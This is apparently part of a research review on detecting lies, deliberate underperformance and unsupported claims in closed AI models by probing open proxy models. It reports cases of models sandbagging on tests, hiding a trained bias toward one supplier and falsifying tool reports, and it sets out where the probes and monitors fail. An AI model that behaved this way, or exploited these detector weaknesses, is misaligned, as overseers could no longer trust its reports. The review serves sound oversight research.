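A model's false statement can be sincere even when the model normally gets the fact right. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They conclude that the instruction had probably changed its belief. When they gave Gemini less plausible roles, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.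 Two false claims about identity can therefore differ in sincerity, and here the researchers had to prompt the model further to tell them apart.

Deliberate failure is harder to detect from a transcript. Sometimes the model admits it. Smith and colleagues describe Gemma 3 answering a dangerous multiple-choice question incorrectly, then telling the user that it had done so on purpose. More often the auditor has only a wrong answer. Cooney and colleagues trained a model to do badly at maths in English and normally in other languages, so an auditor who asked the same questions in Spanish would discover the hidden ability. This still wouldn't show that the model knows it is underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe on the model's own activations to separate its denials of underperforming from honest denials, with an AUROC of only 0.63. The figure rose to 0.93 when the conversation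 already included an example of the model answering a maths question badly. They suggest that, without such an example, the model may not believe that it underperforms, in which case its denials were not lies that the probe could detect.

A fabricated tool result is the easiest of these cases if the auditor has the real tool output. Zhang and colleagues scored their replay probe against a judge's labels for falsified reports, so its success shows that a proxy can detect falsification, but not that it detected intent.

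When a model leaves something out, a single transcript may contain nothing wrong. FAR.AI's model, which promotes one supplier, recommended that supplier in response to 158 of 159 test questions from business customers about computing hardware, and to none of 159 from other customers. Any one of those recommendations could be honest advice, so the bias becomes visible only when someone compares the two groups.

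### Background knowledge

People use background knowledge to infer beliefs from words. If a colleague has just read an email aloud and then denies that it exists, we conclude that the denial is a lie, because we know how people's memories work. An auditor can reason about a model in the same way, given a premise such as "models of this kind rarely forget a tool result from the previous turn". The proxy may have learned such regularities from its training data, in which case the auditor can learn something new from it even though it has seen only the same transcript.

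Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something, and an outsider can use some of them on a closed model. The first is clear evidence in the context. The second is the model's answer when nothing pushes it towards a false one. In one experiment, they kept only the exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pressed it to switch. An outsider with API access could do the same, and the answers given without the hint would be new evidence from the target. The third is knowledge of what the model learned in training. Outsiders mostly lack this for a closed model, except for facts so well known that any capable model will have learned them.

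To support a general premise about lying, researchers need models whose beliefs they have established some other way. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They contrast an opossum playing dead, which is a reflex, with a poker player's bluff, which depends on what the player thinks the opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to lie or keep secrets, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. A probe trained on such models may have learned to recognise a habit of speech rather than lying.

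### How far one alarm should move an auditor

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the probability of the alarm if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports from a closed agent, the proxy's probe detects false reports well but responds the same way to mistakes and lies.

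| Type of report | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| False by mistake | 80 | 90% | 72 |
| Knowingly false | 20 | 90% | 18 |

The likelihood ratio for "this report is false" is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. An alarm therefore raises the odds that a report is false from 100:900 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. It also raises the probability that the report is knowingly false from 2% to 18/135, or 13%. This increase doesn't show that the probe detects lying, because it comes entirely from the report being more likely to be false. Among false reports, the odds of a lie against a mistake are 20:80 before the alarm and 18:72 after it. Both equal 1:4, so the likelihood ratio between a lie and a mistake is 1. Once the auditor has checked the log and confirmed that the report is false, the alarm gives no further reason to think that the agent lied.

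Testing whether a probe does better than this requires measuring its alarm rate on sincere mistakes as well as on true reports. Both rates must also have the same unit, whereas Zhang and colleagues report detections per run and false alarms per turn.

An auditor who combines a probe with a text-reading judge can make a similar mistake, since both work from the same transcript. A probe alarm with a ratio of 6 and a judge alarm with a ratio of 5 give a combined ratio of 30 only if their errors are independent. If the same suspicious sentence triggered both, the second alarm adds little or no evidence.

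Strong conclusions about a model's beliefs require very large likelihood ratios. Cooney and colleagues give 95% as an example of the confidence that a safety argument might need. Raising the probability of a lie from 2% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 931. FAR.AI's probe, which used its supplier-promoting model's own activations, caught 94% of lies and flagged 3% of honest denials. That is a likelihood ratio of about 31, which would raise 2% to 39%.

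## Detecting unsupported claims and low confidence

Researchers have tested replay most thoroughly on answers that a model writes from supplied documents. Software retrieves passages relevant to a question, the model answers from them, and the auditor checks whether the passages support everything in the answer. A model's confidence in its answer is harder to detect because it is a state of the model that wrote the answer, whereas support depends only on the text.

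### Checking an answer against its source

Rathmayr and colleagues used RAGTruth, a public dataset in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 answered questions, wrote summaries and turned structured records into prose. Human annotators marked every stretch of text that the source did not support. The researchers labeled each response 1 if it contained any such stretch and 0 if not. They trained their probes on 15,090 responses and tested them on 2,700 others.

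The probe's input is the proxy's middle-layer vector, averaged over the response. This vector has 2,048 to 5,120 components, depending on the proxy, and a probe with that many weights can memorise its training set. At default settings, probes on the full vectors reached an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on the training responses but only 0.786 to 0.851 on the test responses. The researchers therefore rescaled the components to equal variance and projected each vector onto the 512 directions along which the training vectors varied most. This left 513 numbers to learn, and test AUROC rose to between 0.879 and 0.894. Probes on the full vectors did slightly better (0.886 to 0.900) once the researchers tuned the penalty on large weights. The gain therefore comes from limiting how much the probe can memorise, which does not require the projection.

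The choice of proxy made little difference. Qwen2.5 scored 0.879 with 3 billion parameters, 0.884 with 7 billion and 0.894 with 14 billion, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.888.

These figures pool the answers of all six writers, which makes the task easier. The table gives the AUROC on each writer's answers separately, for the 14-billion-parameter proxy and for LettuceDetect, a text classifier trained on the same annotations.

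| Writer | Answers with an unsupported claim | Text classifier | Probe | Weighted average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
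| All pooled | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

The probe's mean AUROC over the six writers is 0.857, well below the pooled 0.894. Pooling can raise the score because the writers have different error rates, so recognising the writer helps predict errors. A detector that recognised only which model wrote an answer, and scored it by that model's error rate, would do no better than chance within each row of the table, but its pooled AUROC would be 0.72 given these error rates.

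The first two rows are the closest to a real audit of a closed model, but they also have the least evidence. Only 42 of GPT-4's 450 test answers contained an unsupported claim, so the 95% interval for the combined score runs from 0.807 to 0.930. Adding the text classifier raised the probe's F1 on these two writers from about 0.40 to between 0.56 and 0.58.

The training data also includes answers from all six models, so the researchers checked how the probe performs on a model it wasn't trained on. RAGTruth gives every model the same prompts, so if they had held out only GPT-4's answers, the probe would still have trained on the other five models' answers to GPT-4's test prompts. When they held out those prompts as well, AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, with an interval of −0.018 to +0.013 across the six models. They conclude that an unfamiliar model lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.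 But all six models date from 2023, and a current closed model may make subtler mistakes than they do.

The researchers also tested whether the probe was mostly detecting length, since a long answer has more room for an unsupported claim. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664. When they compared only answers of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of the probe's performance.

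The study doesn't compare the proxy with a probe on the writer's own activations, so it can't show how much an auditor loses by using a proxy. For GPT-4, only OpenAI could run that comparison. CH-Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with open models in 2023. They passed text written by Llama 2 13B through the 7B and 70B versions, trained new probes on each, and found no statistically significant difference from probes on the 13B model itself. This is encouraging for replay, although all three models belong to one family.

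### How much the proxy has to know

An earlier study, *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026), tested seven proxies with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. It trained a set of classifiers on eighteen kinds of measurement from each proxy's computation, such as how much each part of the model attended to the source document. Each proxy's best AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.814 and 0.837, although the largest proxy was eighteen times the size of the smallest. The 3-billion-parameter Llama did slightly better than the 8-billion one.

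One of the eighteen measurements is the score of a separate text classifier. This score is the same for every proxy, so it could make the proxies look more alike. It probably explains only a little of the agreement, because the attention measurements accounted for over 88% of the feature importance in one of the classifiers. The processed data didn't record which generator wrote each answer, so the "per-generator" results come from artificial groups of 377 answers each and can't show whether the method works equally well on every generator.

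On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that Singh and colleagues had kept out of training, their seven proxies reached a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) of 67% to 70%. MiniCheck, a text-reading model built to check claims against documents, reached 75%. Singh and colleagues attribute their proxies' results to the training data, in which they had cut source documents to 1,200 characters, while the benchmark's documents average about 3,000. On RAGTruth, however, Rathmayr and colleagues measured MiniCheck at 0.663, far below their probes. Each approach did better on the kind of data its developers had trained it for, so the probes' lead on RAGTruth may come largely from training on similar data.

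A small proxy can do well at this task because the source passages are in its input. Checking a claim without a source also requires knowledge of the world. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied invented names, dates and citations in long answers that five open models wrote from memory. They trained a probe on each model's activations, together with small adapters that adjusted the model itself, and then ran the other models' answers through that model. The probe's AUROC on those answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. The probes therefore seem to detect mostly something about the content, and little that is available only inside the model that wrote it.

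Model size mattered more here. Larger proxies did better on every writer's text, though they also had larger adapters, which may explain part of the difference. Every proxy did worse on text from larger writers. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model states true facts that a smaller one has never learned, so the smaller one can't tell them from inventions. An outsider who audits a leading closed model with a smaller open one should expect this problem. For example, if the closed model correctly names an obscure nineteenth-century botanist, the proxy may treat the name as made up.

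Even on a model's own text, these probes miss many errors. With Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.90 but caught only 72% of invented details at a threshold that also flagged 10% of genuine ones.

### Probes and verdicts from the same model

Rathmayr and colleagues' four proxies did worse when asked whether an answer contained an unsupported claim (AUROC 0.418 to 0.728) than when probed (0.879 to 0.894). Within the Qwen family, the AUROC for direct questioning rose with model size, from 0.661 at 3 billion parameters to 0.728 at 14 billion.

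Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest and did worse than guessing, as it tended to give supported answers a higher probability of being unsupported than unsupported ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen almost never answered "yes". These failures suggest that the untuned prompt suited the models badly, and the researchers describe the verdict scores as a lower bound on what prompting could achieve.

Obeso and colleagues made a stronger comparison between probes and a model's own verdicts. After a model had written a long answer, they quoted one of its sentences back and asked whether it contained a hallucination, a format they chose after extensive experiments with others. The verdicts had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. They then fine-tuned the models to give the right verdict, so the probe was no longer the only method trained on labelled examples.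 This improved the results only marginally, and they concluded that activations work better than verdicts on long text.

Their judges had to answer "yes" or "no" at once, and the researchers acknowledge that training with written reasoning might have helped. Judges can also use tools. The study's labels came from a text-reading judge, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, which agreed with a human checker on 42 of 50 details. When the researchers planted errors in correct text, the same procedure caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Obeso and colleagues' probes approximate this judge's labels at a much lower cost, so their results can't show that a probe detects errors a good judge would miss.

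Text-reading methods are also competitive on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.818 for a 2-billion-parameter model trained to write out the unsupported passages. Their 14-billion-parameter probe reached 0.763 alone and 0.820 when combined with the text classifier. The combination's higher AUROC shows that the activations add something to that classifier, but they might not add anything to a text-reading model of the proxy's size trained on the same labels.

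### Whose confidence?

In this research, "confidence" can mean the chance that an answer is correct, which depends on the answer and the facts. It can also mean how strongly the target model favoured its answer over the alternatives, which depends on the target's internal state. The two differ when a model strongly favours a false answer or only weakly favours a correct one.

The idea of using another model's confidence dates from when GPT-4 returned no probabilities. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) used the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to its own answer to a multiple-choice question as the confidence score for GPT-4's answer to the same question. This is a parallel run that uses output probabilities instead of activations. Llama never received GPT-4's answer, so its score would have been the same whichever option GPT-4 had chosen.

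The study's main measure, called AUC in the paper, is different from AUROC. It is the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cut-off. Suppose a model answers four questions and, from most to least confident, gets them right, right, wrong and right. The accuracies at the four cut-offs are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, which average 0.85. Random confidence would give an average of 0.75, the model's overall accuracy. The AUROC for the same ranking is only 0.67, because the wrong answer ranks below two of the three right ones. An accurate model can therefore have a high AUC even if its confidence scores are poor.

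Across twelve sets of questions, using Llama's probabilities instead of GPT-4's stated confidence raised the AUC from 0.805 to 0.821, but the AUROC only from 0.650 to 0.657. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, Llama's probabilities had an AUROC below 0.55, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4's stated confidence.

Combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama's probability worked better. GPT-4 had stated a confidence of 0.9 for half the questions, which left those answers tied. Adding 0.1% of Llama's probability broke the ties and raised the AUROC to 0.692. The best mixture reached 0.699. Sampling GPT-4 several times and combining its stated confidences did better than either mixture, at 0.719, without a second model.

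Shrivastava and colleagues' explanation for the effect is that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. GPT-4's correctness had a correlation of 0.39 with Llama 2 70B's, but only 0.19 with that of the weaker 13B version. Llama's probability is therefore only indirect evidence about GPT-4, through the difficulty of the question.

### Training the proxy to imitate the target

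A proxy trained to write like the target might come closer to the target's confidence. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, tried this with GPT-4 and two large open models as targets. They took 100 prompts, half of them from the dataset they would test on, and collected ten answers to each from the target. They fine-tuned the proxy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, to predict those answers token by token. At the same time, they trained a second small model to distinguish the proxy's answers from the target's, and rewarded the proxy for answers that the second model classified as the target's.

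To score a new answer, they replay it through the trained proxy and record its logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. Normalisation discards the overall size of these scores. Logits of 19 and 17 for two candidate tokens give the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 2, because only the difference counts. Cui and colleagues treat large logits as a sign of more evidence and define

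EU = K / Σ(αₖ + 1),

where K is the number of top candidates and αₖ is each one's logit, with negative values set to zero. In the example, EU is 2/(20 + 18), or about 0.05, for the larger pair and 2/(5 + 3) = 0.25 for the smaller. They multiply EU by a measure of how evenly the evidence is spread over the candidates, then average the product over the most uncertain fifth of the tokens.

On GPT-4's answers, the AUROC for telling correct from incorrect was 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on biomedical questions and 0.689 on trivia. For TruthfulQA, the study also gives results for the same proxy without the special training and, where the target is open, for a similar score computed from the target's own logits:

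| Target | Target's own logits | Untrained proxy | Trained proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not available | 0.778 | 0.808 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.722 | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.660 | 0.723 | 0.748 |

Training the proxy on the target's answers added only 0.02 to 0.03. Even untrained, the proxy predicted the correctness of the target's answers better than the target's own logits did. It probably does this by giving low scores to answers that don't fit what it has learned about the world, since it had learned nothing about the target and couldn't have recovered the target's confidence. On trivia, however, Qwen3's own logits beat the trained proxy, 0.752 to 0.694.

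Cui and colleagues describe the trained proxy as knowing whether the target knows the answer, but they score it on predicting whether the target's answer is correct. A test of the stronger claim would check whether the proxy can separate the target's high-confidence wrong answers from its low-confidence ones. An open model could serve as the target, since its own probabilities would supply the confidence labels.

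The same distinction between correctness and confidence affects how to judge methods that sample the target repeatedly. Cui and colleagues count it as a weakness that these methods miss errors the target repeats every time, and it is one when the goal is to predict correctness. But when the goal is to measure the target's confidence, "very sure" may be the right result for a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten. An outsider with that goal has more reason to sample the target's answers than to read a proxy's logits.

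### From unsupported claims to deception

An agent's report should be supported by its execution log, much as an answer should be supported by its source passages. The RAGTruth results therefore give good reason to expect that a suitably trained probe would flag reported deletions that aren't in the log.

However, the training would have to match the task. Without retraining, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another dataset, HaluEval, but only 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. An agent's transcript can also be many times longer than any of their RAGTruth test inputs.

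A probe's accuracy also depends on how the errors in its training data arose. CH-Wang and colleagues compared mistakes that a model had made by itself with mismatches that people or software had created by editing a response or its source. On natural mistakes, probes trained on edited examples had lower F1 scores than probes trained on natural ones in all three tasks: 0.66 versus 0.75 on news summaries, 0.83 versus 0.94 on dialogue, and 0.71 versus 0.90 on restaurant descriptions. When probes trained on natural mistakes were tested on edited examples, the one for summaries scored only 0.17, perhaps because the two sets had different annotation instructions, while the other two still did well. Deliberate lies may differ from honest errors at least as much as edited errors differ from natural ones, and a model that is trying to mislead could choose wording that looks well supported. It could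 also leave out a damaging fact, and a probe for unsupported claims isn't designed to detect omissions.

Low confidence doesn't reliably distinguish lies from mistakes. If a closed model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, an open proxy model will probably assign the statement a low probability whether the closed model was mistaken or lying. The proxy's confidence might be more useful for detecting deliberate failure on a test. When a small open model answers a question correctly and with high probability, and a much stronger closed model gets it wrong, the failure is more suspicious than one on a question that is hard for both. It could still be an ordinary mistake. An auditor could also make this comparison from the open model's outputs, without reading its activations.

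## Whether different models represent the same property alike

Parallel runs, transferred probes and some uses of replay rely on the proxy and the target representing a property in compatible ways. Outsiders can't check this on a closed model, but researchers can check it on pairs of open models.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that models end up alike. They propose that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind the data. Their main reason is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn to do more have less room to differ. They also expect larger models to come closer to the best available representation and to prefer simple solutions.

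Huh and colleagues compare models by checking whether they place the same examples close together. For each example in a set, they find the k examples with the most similar vectors in each of two models, then measure the share that appears on both lists. If k is ten and the two lists for a caption about a lighthouse have four captions in common, it scores 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks agreed more with one another on this measure. Better language models also agreed more with vision models when the language models processed Wikipedia captions and the vision models processed the matching images. But that agreement reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

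Later papers disagree about how much of this convergence is real. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence overwhelming, though it finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the critique in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement on how examples relate to one another survived calibration and generally grew with model capacity, but it weakened substantially as the test required a closer match in actual distances. A linear probe depends on these distances, so it needs more than agreement about neighbours.

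The hypothesis also provides little information about the properties an auditor cares about most. Two models can both represent lighthouse captions as similar to harbour captions and still differ in how they represent a lie. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models can't converge on information available to only one of them. If a developer trains a model to favour one supplier and hide it, there is no reason to expect any other model to represent that goal.

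### Why nobody can copy a probe's weights across

Models differ in width and depth. Qwen3 4B has 36 layers and vectors with 2,560 components, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 components. A probe trained on Qwen's vectors has 2,560 weights, so its dot product with a Llama vector is undefined. The twentieth layer is also a different stage of the computation in each model.

Even two models of the same shape can use different coordinate axes. Training doesn't favour any particular set of axes for the residual stream. If someone rotated all of its vectors and adjusted the weights that read from it and write to it, a typical transformer would produce the same output. The toy probe from the first section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −1, shows what this does to a copied probe. Suppose a second model holds the same information turned by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x):

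| Token | Label | h in the first model | Score | h in the second model | Score with copied weights | Score with rotated weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unsupported | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −5 | 2 |
| B | Unsupported | (3, 2) | 3 | (−2, 3) | −8 | 3 |
| C | Supported | (0, 1) | −2 | (−1, 0) | −3 | −2 |
| D | Supported | (1, 3) | −2 | (−3, 1) | −8 | −2 |

With the copied weights, the supported token C gets the highest score and the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.375. The second model contains the same information, but the probe's weights point in the wrong direction. Applying the same rotation to the weights corrects this.

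Bakker and Louizos ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same width and depth. Probes copied between them had an average AUROC of 0.480 on trivia questions, no better than guessing. After the researchers converted both models to shared coordinates, the average was 0.940.

### Distances to shared anchors

The shared coordinates come from a method that Moschella and colleagues introduced in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). Instead of recording where an example lies on a model's own axes, it records how far the example lies from a fixed set of other examples, called anchors. The distance is an angle:

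s(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) ).

With anchors a₁ to a_k, model m describes an example x by the list

r(x) = [ s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k)) ],

where h is the model's own activation vector. The list has k numbers whatever the model's width. Rotating all the vectors leaves every angle unchanged, and so does multiplying all of them by the same positive number.

An invented model with two-component vectors represents three anchors: a bread recipe as (1, 0), a guide to picking locks as (0, 1) and a chemistry homework question as (1, 1). It represents a new request as (1, 2). The cosine of the angle between the request and the recipe is 1/√5, or 0.447, so the angle is 1.11 radians (63 degrees). A second invented model, with three-component vectors, represents the same anchors, in the same order, as (0, 3, 0), (0, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2), and the same request as (1, 2, 4).

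| Anchor | Distance in the two-component model | Distance in the three-component model |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Lock-picking guide | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Homework question | 0.32 | 0.39 |

Suppose a probe for risky requests, trained on the smaller model, subtracts the distance to the lock-picking guide from the distance to the recipe. It gives the request a score of 1.11 − 0.46 = 0.65 in the smaller model and 1.12 − 0.51 = 0.61 in the larger one. The same weights now work in both because the two models place the request at about the same distances from the anchors. If the larger model had placed the request close to the recipe, the probe would have failed without warning.

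Bakker and Louizos join the vectors from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the long vector has 131,072 numbers, and measuring the angles reduces it to a list of 300 or 600. They train and transfer their probes on these lists.

### How much survives the move

They tested this on three tasks. In the trivia task, the probe reads a model's activations just before it answers a multiple-choice question and predicts which option is correct. In the safety task, it predicts whether another model, Llama Guard 3, would label the model's answer unsafe. In the mathematics task, it reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the solution will be correct.

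The trivia and safety tasks used two versions of Llama, three of Qwen, and Mistral 7B. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems, so the mathematics task used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model was the target in turn, with probes taken from the others. The researchers chose among those probes by testing each one on the other source models, so the choice used no labels from the target.

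| Task and dataset | Target's own anchored probe (AUROC) | Transferred probe (AUROC) | Share of above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| Correct option, SciQ | 0.994 | 0.993 | Nearly 100% |
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
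| Correct solution, MATH-500 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The headline figure of at least 85% comes from averaging within each kind of task. For predicting the correct option, the average was 90.7% over six sets of questions (the three in the table and their four-choice versions), which hides the large loss on TruthfulQA. Without the selection step, the average transferred probe on BeaverTails had an AUROC of 0.811 and kept only 69% of the above-chance score.

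The trivia results may be weaker evidence of shared knowledge than they seem, because much of what transfers could be the target's choice of option and its confidence in that choice. A probe that only detected which option the target was about to choose would have an AUROC about equal to the target's accuracy, which averaged 69% on TruthfulQA, 87% on MMLU and 96% on SciQ. Transferred probes can detect that choice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.983. They also predicted the correct option better when the target was more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.98 over 36 combinations of model and dataset).

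On TruthfulQA, where the models most often chose a false answer, their own probes still reached 0.891, so the activations held information about the truth beyond the chosen option. Most of the transferred probes' losses occurred on this dataset. The worst case was Llama 3.2 3B, which answered 56% of these questions correctly. Its own probe worked well, but every probe from another model was close to chance. An auditor looking for lies needs a probe that works when a model's answer differs from what the model represents as true.

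The most striking success is a transfer from the smallest to the largest model in one family. A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter one when predicting correct answers to MMLU questions, compared with 0.960 for the large model's own probe. On the small model, the same kind of probe scored only 0.682, and a probe transferred from the large model scored 0.505. The small model seems to have had roughly the right direction but too little knowledge to use it.

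### Where transfer breaks down

Bakker and Louizos then tested their probes on model families they had not used to develop or select the probes. This is closer to the position of an outsider, who has to treat a closed model as a new family unless its developer says otherwise. The table gives the transferred probe's AUROC, with the AUROC of a probe trained on the target model in brackets.

| Task | OLMo 3 7B | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-OSS 20B |
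|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer, BeaverTails | 0.792 (0.951) | 0.630 (0.856) | 0.575 (0.852) |
| Unsafe answer, Toxic-chat | 0.876 (0.896) | 0.726 (0.869) | 0.669 (0.731) |
| Correct solution, MATH-500 | Used as a source | Used as a source | 0.524 (0.787) |

GPT-OSS is an open-weight model from OpenAI. A probe trained on its activations scored 0.787 at predicting whether a solution would be correct, so the activations do contain that information, but probes from the other four models were almost useless on GPT-OSS. It is the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, which means it sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks. Bakker and Louizos say this may have contributed to the failure, but they can't separate it from other differences. Probes did transfer to GPT-OSS on trivia, where they predicted the correct option with an average AUROC of 0.944. Successful transfer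 on one task is therefore weak evidence that probes will transfer on another.

The BeaverTails figures are less certain because these newer models rarely gave unsafe answers. A test set of 200 would contain only about two to ten unsafe answers, and one of OLMo's three test sets contained none. The standard error for GPT-OSS is 0.126, so its probe could be anywhere from no better than guessing to fairly good.

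AUROC also understates the loss at a usable threshold. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the original six models' own probes caught 82% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails, while the transferred probes caught 63.5%. Performance fell further when the data changed along with the model. Probes trained on BeaverTails and tested on another model's Toxic-chat answers had an AUROC of 0.651. An outsider who develops a probe on open models and public datasets would normally face both changes.

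Bakker and Louizos tested whether transfer works better between models that arrange the anchors more similarly. The rank correlation between similarity and average AUROC was only 0.15, and none of the measures they tried reliably predicted how well an individual transfer would work. For now, an auditor needs labelled examples from the target to find out whether a particular transfer works.

### Learned maps and per-model adapters

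The alternative to anchors is to learn a translation between the two models. Researchers run both models on the same texts and fit a matrix M and an offset c so that

h_A ≈ M h_B + c,

where h_A and h_B are the source's and the target's activations. A probe with weights w then gives the target the score w·(M h_B + c), which equals (Mᵀw)·h_B plus a constant. The translated probe is therefore just another list of weights, Mᵀw, and costs no more to run than the original.

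In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted such maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. A probe transferred from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter model was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) used learned maps for interventions, which change a model's behaviour by altering its activations. They fitted a separate map for each pair of models, including pairs from different families.

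Detecting a property seems to transfer between models better than controlling it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted linear maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 neutral texts. Translated probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC. Translated directions for pushing a model towards truthful or positive answers kept 44% to 93% of their effect, doing worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases.

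*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) compared several kinds of map between models, using six models from four families. The most restricted map, which allows only a rotation and was fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences, worked best. With the same kind of probe, it had a median AUROC of 0.82 over four tasks, compared with 0.71 for Bakker and Louizos's anchor method. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. On safe and unsafe prompts that look alike, with false alarms held to about 5%, a simple probe moved by rotation caught 81% of the unsafe prompts. The target model's own probe caught 86%, and the anchor method caught 6% or 41%, depending on the probe.

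These figures depend on setting the threshold with the right kind of safe prompts. When Alpman and Altun used safe prompts from another dataset, the false alarm rate rose from about 5% to 31%. The rate for the target's own probe was 27%, so most of the error came from the change of data rather than the change of model.

The simple probe points from the average activation of the negative examples to the average of the positive ones. Probes tuned more closely to the source model could do better on that model and worse on others, because part of what they detect is specific to the source model. On TruthfulQA, giving one such probe more training data raised its AUROC on its own model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on other models from 0.72 to 0.62.

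More flexible maps matched the two models' activations more closely but transferred probes less well. In the 20,000 sentences used for fitting, 97% of the variation in activations lay along a quarter of the directions. A flexible map reproduces those directions accurately and shrinks the others, which contained a substantial part of the probes for truthfulness and mathematics. A map fitted on encyclopaedia-style text could likewise shrink a direction that matters for deception, because such text is unlikely to make activations vary much along it.

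The largest losses came when the label described the model's behaviour rather than its input. For properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, the simple probes kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC. Alpman and Altun also tried to predict sycophancy, defined here as changing an answer to match the user's stated opinion. One type of probe fell from 0.82 on its own model to 0.62 on others, and the simple type fell from 0.78 to 0.71. The models were often sycophantic on different prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The test covered only 32 claims and four models, but it suggests that probes for the content of a text transfer between models better than probes for how a model will respond to it.

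ACT-ViT, a detector of false answers, takes a third approach. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, treat a model's activations as an image, with layers along one side and tokens along the other, and process it with a type of network used for images. Each language model has its own linear adapter, which feeds its activations into a shared detector that can learn from several models' labelled examples at once. But each new target needs an adapter trained on its own activations, so an outsider can't prepare the whole detector in advance. By contrast, Bakker and Louizos's anchors need no trained component for the target, and a learned map needs only unlabelled text.

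### Whether a related proxy is a better one

If models that share an ancestor represent properties more similarly, an outsider should choose an open model related to the target. Google has released the Gemma models and OpenAI has released GPT-OSS, so some closed models have an open counterpart from the same developer, though outsiders may not know how closely the two are related.

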